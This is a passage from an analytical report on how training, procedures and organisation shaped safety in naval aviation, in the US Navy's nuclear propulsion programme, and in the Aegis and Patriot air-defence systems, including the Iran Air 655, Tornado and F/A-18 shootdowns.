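Some pilots objected that graduates might use the technique to press on through bad weather instead of escaping from it. Kahn and colleagues feared that a little familiarity with AI would cause the same overconfidence. Bryan and colleagues responded by adding an exercise in which graduates had to try to fly to a particular place in simulated cloud. The task needs a full instrument qualification, and the exercise was meant to make graduates discover that they could not do it. The twenty volunteers did not take this exercise, so the study did not test whether it worked.

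### The checklist

The researchers typed the steps of the technique on a card and fixed it to the instrument panel, so the Illinois pilots did not have to memorise them. The one failure occurred when a pilot left out the step of adjusting the propeller and power, and the airplane sank to about 100 feet above the ground before the instructor spoke up.

An omitted step had destroyed a much larger aircraft two decades earlier. On 30 October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on take-off at Wright Field in Ohio, killing the Army pilot Ployer Hill and Boeing's test pilot Leslie Tower. The Army board's findings, reproduced in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), ruled out structural and engine failure. The airplane had taken off with its elevator still locked. The elevator is the movable tail surface that raises and lowers the nose,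 and the lock protected it from wind while the airplane was parked.

The board worked out why experienced pilots had not noticed that the elevator was locked. The lock had several positions, and most of them would have prevented take-off or kept the pilot from getting into the seat. The elevator had stuck in the one position that allowed the airplane to take off almost normally. Once it was airborne, the force on the tail grew with the square of the speed and pushed the nose up until the wings stalled. Pushing the controls forward raised the nose further, because it moved small tabs on the locked elevator.

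The board could not decide whether the crew had forgotten the lock, released it only partly, or released it fully and had it stick. But in an account reproduced in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, the surviving co-pilot said, "Neither Hill nor I had unlocked the controls." The Model 299's locks were hidden inside the aircraft, whereas earlier aircraft, he explained, had used a piece of wood with a red streamer that anyone could see.

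The Model 299's crew needed a reminder at the right moment, and more knowledge of aerodynamics would not have saved them. *Where did checklists come from?* (Schultz, 2012) credits the crash with persuading the Air Corps to adopt written checklists, which set out each step in order. A checklist puts part of what the pilot knows on paper, so the pilot does not have to rely on memory when stressed or distracted. But it can only catch mistakes that its writers expected, and the pilot still has to understand the airplane when something else goes wrong. A lock that the crew could see would have been a simpler remedy for the Model 299, because it would have made the reminder less necessary.

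### One best way to fly

Checklists covered individual tasks, but in the early 1950s each US naval squadron still had its own standard procedures for much of the rest, and these changed whenever a new commander or operations officer arrived. This had caused few problems with propeller aircraft, whose cockpits were so alike that an experienced pilot changing types needed to learn little more than how to start the engine and what speeds to fly. Jets responded slowly to the throttle, burned fuel quickly and gave the pilot less time to correct a bad landing approach. Dunn writes that a pilot's introduction to a new aircraft often consisted of reading the handbook, finding the controls blindfolded, being told how to start the engine and being wished "good luck".

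In 1958 the Navy created replacement air groups, which trained pilots and mechanics on a particular aircraft before they joined a squadron. The Navy had run similar training during the Second World War and then abandoned it. Those who argued for bringing it back cited, among other things, the experience of the Air Force, which had introduced its new fighters with carefully organised training and had far fewer problems.

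Pilots from different training groups then met and found they had learned different methods. Vice Admiral Robert Pirie, who was in charge of naval aviation in Washington, decided there must be one best way to perform each task. So in May 1961 the Navy adopted the Naval Aviation Training and Operating Procedures Standardization programme (NATOPS). Within a year it had issued manuals for 47 aircraft.

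Pirie had the manuals written by lieutenants and lieutenant commanders who were flying the aircraft in the fleet, rather than by his own staff, who were all experienced aviators. Every level of command had to approve the drafts, and the Navy used the introduction to each manual to invite any reader to propose changes. Evaluators, the first of whom had trained on an Air Force course, visited squadrons to test whether pilots knew the procedures and understood the aircraft's systems. The Navy could now correct, teach and examine knowledge that had belonged to individual pilots.

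Many aviators feared that standard procedures would weaken a pilot's ability to think in an emergency or in combat. Dunn, a former carrier pilot, sees no loss of initiative since, but he offers only his own judgement. Standard procedures need not conflict with initiative, since a pilot who handles routine tasks by habit has more attention left for unusual ones. Standardisation matters less for simple machines. The Coast Guard Aviation Association's *1962* reports that Coast Guard air stations had conflicting procedures before their first standard manual, yet had fewer accidents than one might expect because their aircraft were relatively simple.

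### What lowered the accident rate

Dunn gives the following figures for the Navy and Marine Corps. The mishap rate is the number of major accidents per 100,000 flight hours.

| Period | Mishap rate | Major accidents | Aircraft lost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | almost 55 | – | 776 | 535 |
| Fiscal year 1956 | 33.5 | – | 574 | 406 |
| Year before replacement groups | – | 1,106 | 613 | 358 |
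| 2009 | about 1 | 11 | – | – |

Between the start of 1958 and the end of 1963, the rate fell by more than half. It had already fallen by about 39% between 1954 and fiscal 1956, before NATOPS or the replacement groups existed, so NATOPS may not explain the later fall. During the earlier fall, carriers were adopting two British inventions. An angled deck let a pilot who missed the arresting wires fly off and try again instead of running into parked aircraft, and an optical landing system showed pilots whether they were too high or too low. These inventions could prevent accidents only at carriers, and Dunn notes that serious problems continued ashore.

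Among the individual causes, the evidence is best for the replacement groups. In the groups' first year, 1 in 24 of their graduates had an accident in which the pilot was a factor, compared with 1 in 9 of the pilots trained by squadrons. The groups had trained 28% of the pilots in the comparison. If every pilot had matched their graduates' record, the share having such accidents would have been about 55% lower. That probably overstates the benefit, because the figures are per pilot rather than per hour flown, and many of the graduates had spent only part of the year in the fleet.

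No comparison of this kind exists for NATOPS. It began more than three years into the six-year decline, and Dunn doesn't give yearly rates that would show whether the decline sped up after 1961. The Navy was also changing how it selected pilots, maintained aircraft and supplied parts. Better aircraft are a less convincing explanation for these years, since the fleet was flying some of its most difficult jets. Dunn accepts that all of these helped but considers the replacement groups and NATOPS central. The figures support him on the replacement groups, but the case for NATOPS rests mainly on the experience of people who flew before and after it.

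The later fall from 1,106 major accidents to 11 is even harder to attribute, partly because the Navy also flew much less. If the accident rate in the earlier year was close to that of fiscal 1956, Navy pilots flew about 3.3 million hours that year, compared with roughly 1.1 million in 2009. The rate per flight hour still fell by about 97% between 1956 and 2009, but over that period the Navy also replaced nearly every aircraft it had been flying when Pirie's lieutenants wrote the first manuals.

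## The nuclear propulsion cadre, 1947 to today

A single office has run nuclear propulsion from the start, whereas many offices shared responsibility for making naval aviation safer. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, designs the US Navy's reactors, chooses and trains the people who run them, sets their procedures and inspects their work. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it after the Second World War and led it for more than 33 years. The program is the clearest example of a specialist cadre in a modern armed force. Its safety record is exceptional, but it is hard to work out how much of that record comes from the cadre.

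### How a recruit becomes an operator

Enlisted applicants need a high school diploma, good marks and an interest in technical work. Billy Ray Boyd enlisted from a small Texas town in 2000, and the Navy identified him as a likely nuclear operator after a series of tests, according to The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*. Officer candidates need a college degree with technical training and must also interview with the director, a four-star admiral. Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that the director still personally interviews hundreds of them, a practice that dates back to Rickover.

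After basic training, enlisted recruits study mathematics and practice with equipment at a school in Charleston, South Carolina. They then spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School, studying reactor principles, thermodynamics and radiation at the level of a first-year college course. Officers also spend 24 weeks there, studying the same subjects at graduate level, plus electrical engineering and reactor dynamics (how a reactor's power changes over time).

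Officers and enlisted students next spend 24 weeks learning to run a working reactor, either at a land-based plant in New York State or aboard a former submarine moored permanently at Charleston. They stand watch under experienced operators, practise normal running and emergencies, and must qualify on that reactor before they join a ship. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), they must then qualify again from scratch on the ship's own plant, and they continue with lectures and emergency drills for as long as they serve aboard.

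Officers take more examinations as they are promoted. According to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), an officer must pass a written examination and a series of oral ones at headquarters before running a ship's engineering department. Officers about to command a nuclear-powered ship attend a three-month course there, with more written and oral examinations.

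An officer has 48 weeks of nuclear training before joining a first ship, compared with 18 weeks for the Army's special operations robotics integrators. The cadre is also small. Naval Reactors has trained and qualified over 158,000 operators since 1952, or about 2,200 a year, whereas the wartime Army graduated more than 158,000 pilots in about six years. The Navy offers nuclear sailors entry bonuses, special duty pay and fast promotion. The training also helps them find civilian jobs, and many colleges give credit for it, up to 77 hours.

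### Theory, procedure and inspection

Rickover held that operators must know what to do and why. Yet Naval Reactors requires them to follow written procedures word for word, which might seem to make knowing why unnecessary.

The oral examination for radiological controls technicians, who oversee work involving radiation, tests procedure and theory together. The technician hears the symptoms of an unusual problem and must state the immediate action to take, say what further measurements are needed, and use the results to identify the fault. A procedure can supply the immediate action, but the diagnosis requires some understanding of how radiation behaves. Kieras and Bovair's control-panel experiment also suggests that operators benefit from understanding how a system works, but quite superficial knowledge was enough there, so it doesn't justify anything like a year of physics and engineering.

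Technicians requalify at least every two and a half years. In between, supervisors pick some of them at random for extra examinations and run unannounced drills. In the shipyards, several groups also check each technician's work. Separate staff keep the radiation exposure records, auditors report to the head of the yard, a resident representative reports directly to the director of Naval Reactors, and headquarters sends its own inspectors. Ships have similar layers of audit and inspection.

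Inspectors look for very small mistakes. A "deficiency" includes anything involving radiation that somebody could have done better. More serious deficiencies count as "incidents", which go to the director for review. As performance improved, Naval Reactors kept lowering the threshold for an incident so that it would still have incidents to learn from. Mueller and colleagues point out that incident counts therefore can't be used to compare decades.

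People who do not work with radiation get much shorter training. Everyone assigned to a nuclear-powered ship is trained at least once a year to recognise warning signs and radioactive materials and to stay behind the barriers. This is a very limited form of general user literacy. A cook or a sonar operator uses the reactor's electricity every day but never has to judge whether the reactor is working properly.

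### Rickover's two jobs

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, to the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. He belonged to the engineering-only category that Congress had created in 1916, so he could no longer command a ship. Greensmith's *Achieving Dominance in the Cyber Domain* describes how Rickover found he was the most senior naval officer there and began giving the others homework. They attended every available lecture and wrote reports on fuels, metals, weight and power. When he later needed a larger staff, he chose to train his own people instead of competing with industry for the few who already understood reactors.

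In August 1947 Rickover asked for control over the assignment and continued education of naval officers working on nuclear power. A year later the Navy put him in charge of a new nuclear power branch, and in 1949 he reached an agreement to run reactor development for the Atomic Energy Commission as well. According to War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), he used his Commission powers rather than his naval ones to assign people to the programme.

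Rickover also looked for support in Congress. He took models and samples of exotic metals to the offices of senators and representatives, and later took members for rides on the first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*. Greensmith thinks Rickover's friends in Congress ultimately saved his career.

His authority covered the machine as well as its operators. He had two competing reactor designs built, one cooled by pressurised water and the other by liquid metal, each with a full-size prototype ashore. *Nautilus* went to sea with the water-cooled design in 1955. Her crew had begun training in July 1952, so some of them had studied the plant for more than two years before they sailed. The second submarine, USS *Seawolf*, used liquid metal until her first refuelling. The Navy then settled on pressurised water and has used it in every nuclear-powered warship since.

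The arrangement remained in place after its founder was gone. An executive order of February 1982, now part of federal law, makes Naval Reactors responsible for a reactor from its first design to its disposal, and for selecting, training and assigning the people who work on it. The director is both an admiral and an official of the Department of Energy.

### The safety record

Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 7,700 reactor-years of operation by August 2025, according to The Canadian Record. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. The War on the Rocks article, which called for a similar organisation to manage naval AI, gave a figure of over 6,200, which was already out of date in 2018. The Navy's 97 reactors add nearly 100 reactor-years every year, so the 2018 total must have been close to 7,000.

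The article also stated that there had been no "radiological incident" in all that time. By the programme's own definition there have been many, because it counts small mistakes as incidents. No accident has ever given anyone an external dose of 10 rem or more, the level at which the Department of Energy must appoint an investigation board. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the federal limit for workers is 5 rem a year. Nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in any year since 1980. In 2025, the average nuclear-trained sailor living aboard ship received less than 3% of the dose an average American gets from natural sources.

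The reactor record covers only radiation accidents, so it does not include the losses of USS *Thresher* and USS *Scorpion*. *Thresher* sank off New England in 1963 and *Scorpion* sank near the Azores in 1968, each with everyone aboard.

Most of these figures come from the Navy, though outsiders have checked some of them. The federal institute for occupational health examined Portsmouth Naval Shipyard and concluded in 1983 that unreported accidents were extremely unlikely. Congressional auditors reviewed the programme's Department of Energy sites for 14 months and stated in 1991 that these sites measured and reported exposure accurately. Both reviews are old, and neither covered ships at sea.

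Veterans have also challenged the Navy's view that its reactors have harmed almost nobody. In 2025 they filed 1,640 claims for radiation injury from the programme, and the Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128. The Navy considers all 128 unjustified and has left new claims out of its published table since 2023. The claims are weak evidence of actual injury, because most of the doses were very small and claims rose sharply after a 2022 law made compensation for toxic exposure easier to get. But the Navy decides which claims appear in the table, even though its own safety is in question.

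A perfect record rules out frequent accidents, but it cannot show that accidents are impossible. If accidents happened at random at a constant rate *λ* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 7,700 reactor-years would be *e*^(−7,700*λ*). That chance falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/7,700, or one accident in roughly 2,600 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years.

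Greensmith contrasts the Navy's record with 13 nuclear accidents in Russian ships. The difference is too large to dismiss as luck, but it is poor evidence about training in particular because the two navies also had different reactors, shipyards and inspectors.

### The plan for a "well-rounded" nuclear officer

Rickover's system could have produced a different career from the one nuclear officers now follow. In the early 1950s the Navy still wanted generalist officers, as in Ernest King's plan, who moved between kinds of ship and returned to school between tours. Nuclear power raised the question of whether such officers would have time to master a reactor.

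The Navy had to settle this question when it chose a captain for *Nautilus*. Rickover wanted Eugene Wilkinson, an experienced engineer. The admiral in charge of Atlantic submarines argued that the captain should above all be an accomplished submariner and did not need a rigorous education in nuclear physics. The Bureau of Personnel sided with Rickover. Hagerott considers this a lasting precedent because the head of a technical organisation had overruled the operational commander on who should command a ship.

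In July 1954 Admiral Robert Carney, the Chief of Naval Operations, asked for a study. He suspected the technology was changing so fast that an officer who left it for a few years would lose touch, so the usual career path would have to change. Rear Admiral H. C. Bruton and his board interviewed officers across the Navy, including nuclear engineers, and reported within weeks.

The board considered handing the reactors to engineers who could not command, but nobody wanted to divide the officer corps further. It instead recommended teaching nuclear engineering to line officers, who could command and who would specialise for a while before returning to varied careers. To make this possible, the Navy would train more nuclear officers than it needed, so that some could always be away at graduate school, at the War College or in other ships. The board also recommended taking the selection of officers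 away from Rickover and giving it to a panel on which his organisation would have one seat.

The Navy's leaders approved this plan but never enforced it. The report described the specialisation as temporary but set no end date, and it recommended a surplus of nuclear officers without specifying how many would be enough. As long as nuclear officers were scarce, the Navy could not spare them for other duties. Hagerott argues that Rickover kept them scarce on purpose, partly to weaken the older culture of the diesel submarines. Rickover continued to select officers for another 28 years.

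The first nuclear captains nevertheless had broad careers. Most had already served in other kinds of ship, and Rickover let some of them pursue further education outside engineering.

### After the *Thresher*

The Navy's court of inquiry thought that flooding in the engine room had most probably caused the loss of *Thresher*. A submarine whose reactor shuts down at depth loses most of the power that could drive it towards the surface, so after the disaster Naval Reactors developed a faster way to restart a reactor. William Wegner, Rickover's longtime deputy, told Hagerott that this procedure became the justification for testing every nuclear officer as an engineer.

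Until 1964, a captain could certify a junior officer as an engineer, and a future captain could qualify as a junior supervisor without ever running the engineering department. From that year, only headquarters could certify an engineer, by examination. An officer also had to serve as a ship's chief engineer before commanding a nuclear-powered ship, except for aircraft carriers, which aviators with nuclear training continued to command.

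Rickover had wanted a rule like this earlier, according to a former colleague, but Vice Admiral William Smedberg, who was in charge of Navy personnel, had blocked it. The sinking gave Rickover a reason for the rule and the political strength to impose it. When the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations asked to see the new policy, Rickover sent Wilkinson to tell them they did not need to see it.

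The additional requirements left officers less time for anything else. Smedberg still hoped to broaden the careers of nuclear officers, whom he considered the best in the Navy, but fewer of them were attending graduate school. Because the Navy had no surplus of nuclear officers, they spent longer at sea and returned to sea more often. More of them resigned as a result, which lengthened the tours of those who stayed. In the late 1960s, 66% left at the end of their initial obligation. The Navy began paying retention bonuses in 1969. Two years later, a nuclear submarine captain wrote that people were queuing to leave the submarine service, as they had once queued to join it.

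The changes also reached officers who would never run a reactor. Between 1959 and 1972 the Naval Academy changed its admissions criteria to admit more future engineers. Specialised technical majors replaced a general degree and compulsory study of a foreign language. The Navy's officer training programme at civilian universities followed. By the mid-1970s naval aviators and surface officers had also adopted more specialised careers.

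### Did reactors require captains who were engineers?

Hagerott argues that Rickover won this shift in a series of bureaucratic contests, helped by the chance event of the *Thresher* disaster, though many officers believe that complex technology made it inevitable. He also disagrees with Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, historians to whom Rickover gave access to his files. They suggested that senior leaders had agreed from the outset that every nuclear line officer must be a specialised engineer. The Bruton report shows that the leaders of 1954 had considered other arrangements and wanted the specialisation to end.

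This evidence shows what the Navy's leaders wanted more clearly than what reactors required. Bruton's board reported in August 1954, before *Nautilus* went to sea, so its members were predicting how hard nuclear ships would be to run. By 1963 Rickover had eight years of experience with them. Hagerott himself accepts that the technology took more of an officer's time and attention than even Rickover had expected.

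Britain is a better test case. When the Royal Navy acquired an American reactor, the S5W, Rickover pressed the British to adopt his methods of choosing officers as well, but they refused. In British submarines, a specialist engineer ran the reactor and could not rise to command, while the captain concentrated on tactics and had only modest nuclear training. The Royal Navy operated reactors of this type for almost half a century without a serious accident or the loss of a ship. Its fleet was much smaller than the American one, so its record is weaker evidence about very rare accidents.

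Evidence from American aircraft carriers suggests the same conclusion. Their captains had nuclear training but had spent their careers in aviation, and the rule about serving as chief engineer did not apply to them. The carriers share the programme's safety record. Vice Admiral Kent Lee, who commanded USS *Enterprise*, spent 14 months training in Rickover's office and later said that five or six months would have been enough.

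British submarines and American carriers both had expert engineers in charge of their reactors, so neither comparison weakens the case for specialist operators. But they suggest that a ship can be safe when its captain has never been its chief engineer, and on this point Hagerott's argument is stronger.

He also claims that the change deprived the Navy of commanders with broad expertise. He quotes Admiral Harry Train, who served from the 1940s to the 1980s: "We have been made captive of our technology." Hagerott worries that officers who spend their formative years mastering one machine will come to think about war in terms of that machine. The change in careers is well documented, but its effect on command is not. War College attendance, which was high among King's admirals and fell later, does not prove how well either group commanded. The clearest harm to the Navy was that officers resigned,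 though well-paid civilian jobs also drew them away.

Defenders of Rickover's system can reply that the safety record justifies these drawbacks. American nuclear-powered warships sail into crowded harbours, and more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies admit them. A single serious accident could close many of those ports and might threaten the whole programme. *Access anywhere, anytime* (Houston, 2026) attributes the record to Rickover's insistence on technical excellence and personal accountability, including leaders who know their plants in depth. This is a strong reason to devote substantial resources to preventing accidents. But it supports the particular career that Rickover imposed only if a broader one would have been less safe, and the British and carrier experience gives no sign of that.

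### What produced the record

Officials emphasise different causes for the safety record of naval nuclear propulsion. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*, Hruby linked the "near flawless safety record" to rigorous training. Houston also mentions reactors that are simple in concept, conservatively designed and thoroughly tested.

The reactor's design has the strongest independent evidence, because some of its effects do not depend on the crew. In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat away from the core and slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms and keep the reaction going. When the engines draw more steam, the water returns to the core cooler and denser. Denser water slows more neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and supplies the extra power. If the water gets too hot, it expands, slows fewer neutrons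 and weakens the reaction. Naval Reactors states that its plants can therefore respond to changes in operation without immediate action by the operator. An operator who makes a mistake usually has some time to notice it.

The wrecks of *Thresher* and *Scorpion* are an extreme case because their reactors have no operators. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) explain in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* that the metal around the fuel corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year in seawater, so it should hold the radioactive material for centuries. Seawater that floods a reactor also cools it. They conclude that the Navy's nuclear-powered ships have had no discernible effect on the environment.

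Design also explains much of the low radiation exposure. Shielding protects the crew whether or not they understand it. The total dose to everyone in the programme in 2025 was about 2% of the 1966 peak, even though the Navy was operating 17% more nuclear-powered ships. One major reason is that engineers reduced the corrosion products that become radioactive inside the plant. Better tools, rehearsals and working methods also helped, so training and discipline account for part of the reduction.

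The physics made all of this easier. Naval Reactors chose one type of reactor early, built full-size prototypes and kept improving the same basic design. What a student learns about neutrons and steam stays true for a whole career, so a year of theory stays useful much longer than it would on a machine that worked differently after every upgrade.

Central control probably matters a great deal, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the other factors. When an inspector finds a weakness, the same headquarters can change the part, the procedure or the examination. A headquarters like this could have given the Model 299 a visible lock instead of relying on a checklist.

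The separate effects of selection and training are even harder to establish. Every operator has gone through both, so there are no unselected but well-trained operators to compare with the others, and no selected operators who took only a short course. Training is surely necessary, since somebody has to maintain the plant, follow the procedures and deal with faults that the design does not correct by itself, but it is unknown whether it has to last 48 weeks. The director's interview, perhaps the best-known feature of the system, has the least evidence behind it.

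### What another technology would need

A navy could copy Rickover's school and examinations for another machine and still not get his results. The nuclear programme has depended on several conditions:

- One organisation controls the machine, its procedures and its operators, and has the authority to stop work or order a redesign. A force that buys a finished product from a company can train its users but may have no power to fix what they find.
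- The machine follows well-understood principles and changes slowly. Carney saw rapid change as a reason for officers to specialise without a break, and he was right that generalists would fall behind. But rapid change also makes a specialist's long course go out of date. A *Virginia*-class submarine's reactor core lasts the planned 33-year life of the ship.
- Students can practise on a working copy of the machine and rehearse its failures before they are responsible for a real one.
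- Mistakes develop slowly enough, or the design limits them well enough, for a trained person to step in.
- A small group can operate the machine on behalf of everyone else. The rest of the crew needs only to respect the barriers, because electricity requires no interpretation. If each user had to judge whether the machine's output was right, a cadre in the engine room could not do that for them.
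- The harm from failure is great enough to persuade a government to pay for all this year after year, and to pay the operators enough that they stay.

Cost has limited the model even within the Navy. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors for fiscal year 2026. The Navy retired all its nuclear-powered surface warships except carriers in the 1990s. They were more expensive and complex to operate than similar conventional ships, according to TWZ's *Nuclear-Powered Trump-Class Battleships Will Reverse One of the Navy's Largest Mistakes*. The Navy now plans to build nuclear-powered battleships, whose reactors will also need crews from Rickover's schools.

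## Automated air defence, 1988 to today

Operators of a naval reactor usually have some time to notice a mistake, but an air defence crew may have less than a minute to decide whether an object on the radar is a missile, an enemy fighter or a friendly aircraft. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, and the US Army's Patriot, which defends bases and ground forces, can both fire without a human decision. The two systems have shot down an Iranian airliner, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Trained people were in charge each time, and analysts still disagree about whether better training would have saved the aircraft.

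### From radar echo to launch

Both systems detect objects by radar. A computer joins the successive echoes from one object into a track, which has a number, position, speed and altitude. The crew or the computer then identifies the object from its position, movement, electronic signals and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The query is a coded radio signal that a transponder aboard the aircraft answers automatically. Modes I, II and IV are military, but any aircraft, including an airliner, can answer in Mode III. An aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder.

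Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the two systems offer nearly the same operating modes:

| Patriot | Aegis | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | IFF and identification doctrines | Checks the computer's labels |
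| Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Decides whether to fire at the threats the computer has picked out |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Stops the computer from firing, if necessary |

An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on separately, for example to send IFF queries automatically within one area. The most important difference is between the last two rows. If the crew does nothing, a system in semi-automatic mode does not fire, while one in automatic mode does.

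John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft and other objects that are harder to classify, and its automatic mode gives the crew few chances to influence a decision. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use this mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

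### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its captain, Will Rogers, also had reason to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civil airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Department of Defense report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team, reconstructs what happened from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

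Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. *Vincennes* detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this failure partly to the darkness of the room, the flight's lateness and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

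About three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor's IFF device picked up replies only from a chosen zone, which did not follow a moving track. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still picking up replies from the airport after the airliner had gone. The weather was also carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

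The crew broadcast repeated warnings on the distress frequencies, but the airliner did not answer. Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening. One officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. One of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship turned at 30 knots to aim the other, so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks.

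Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but waited. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports to the ship's commanders, began to call out that it was descending, although it was climbing through 11,000 feet. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

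### Did the crew overrule Aegis?

According to a common account, Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew overrode it. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that sailors had misread good radar data. Kahn and colleagues make the stronger claim that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft.

The official investigation supports the claim about the data but not the claim about identification. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a single Mode III code from take-off until the missiles struck, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian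 either, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes. Sailors assigned both labels, "assumed enemy" and "F-14".

The machine therefore gave the crew no conclusion to reject, so *Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion. The identification supervisor came closer to automation bias by accepting a signal without asking where the device had picked it up. The altitude mistake was different, because officers believed a colleague's report when their own consoles showed the correct figure.

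Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of information. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

A general lack of training does not explain the disaster well. *Vincennes* held the Navy's highest readiness ratings, and every enlisted sailor on watch in the combat information centre had qualified for the post. But Rogers had moved the most experienced air-warfare officer to the next seat as an adviser, and the replacement had not finished qualifying. The tactical information coordinator considered the replacement weak and began to take the lead. The ship had also missed two exercises designed for the Persian Gulf because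 it deployed early.

Rogers did not normally read the altitude display, because the operators were better trained to do so. The adviser could see the same display but did not check it, later testifying, "I had no reason to doubt them." Both relied on specialists for a number they could have read themselves, and a glance at it would have revealed the mistake. This is some evidence for general user literacy among commanders. But Rogers was watching the gunboats, and the large screens commanders used could not show altitude, so improving the display might have helped more than educating the captain further.

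The frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. The captain decided it was no threat, and some of the crew recognised it as a regular flight that sailors called the "Haj" flight. Their decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for *Sides* and the ship was not fighting gunboats.

Fogarty recommended that crews train against drones flying like airliners among simulated attackers, and that IFF operators learn the drawbacks of each setting. He also recommended that the Navy consider changing its equipment to show altitude on the large screens and make the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft.

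### The Tornado and the F/A-18

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

In the first shootdown, in Kuwait on 22 March, a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules but had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's IFF had also failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. These must include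 the Tornado shootdown, because the batteries in the other shootdown were in automatic mode.

Commanders responded by ordering launchers onto standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, which gave commanders time to check the target again. A few days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and damaged it, but nobody was hurt.

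On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, he had named American Patriots as one of a pilot's main worries. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, killing White.

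Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. According to a summary of Central Command's findings, in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a battery and a headquarters both mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley describes a false track caused by radar interference, with no object there. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead. The accounts may be compatible, because Patriot radars placed close together could create false missile tracks while following the same aircraft.

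The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Besides knowing the procedure for readying a launcher, the director needed to understand what the system would do when a launcher became ready in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

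### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign and probably destroyed them all. Over the same 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft. With so few missiles among so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system could produce mostly false alarms.

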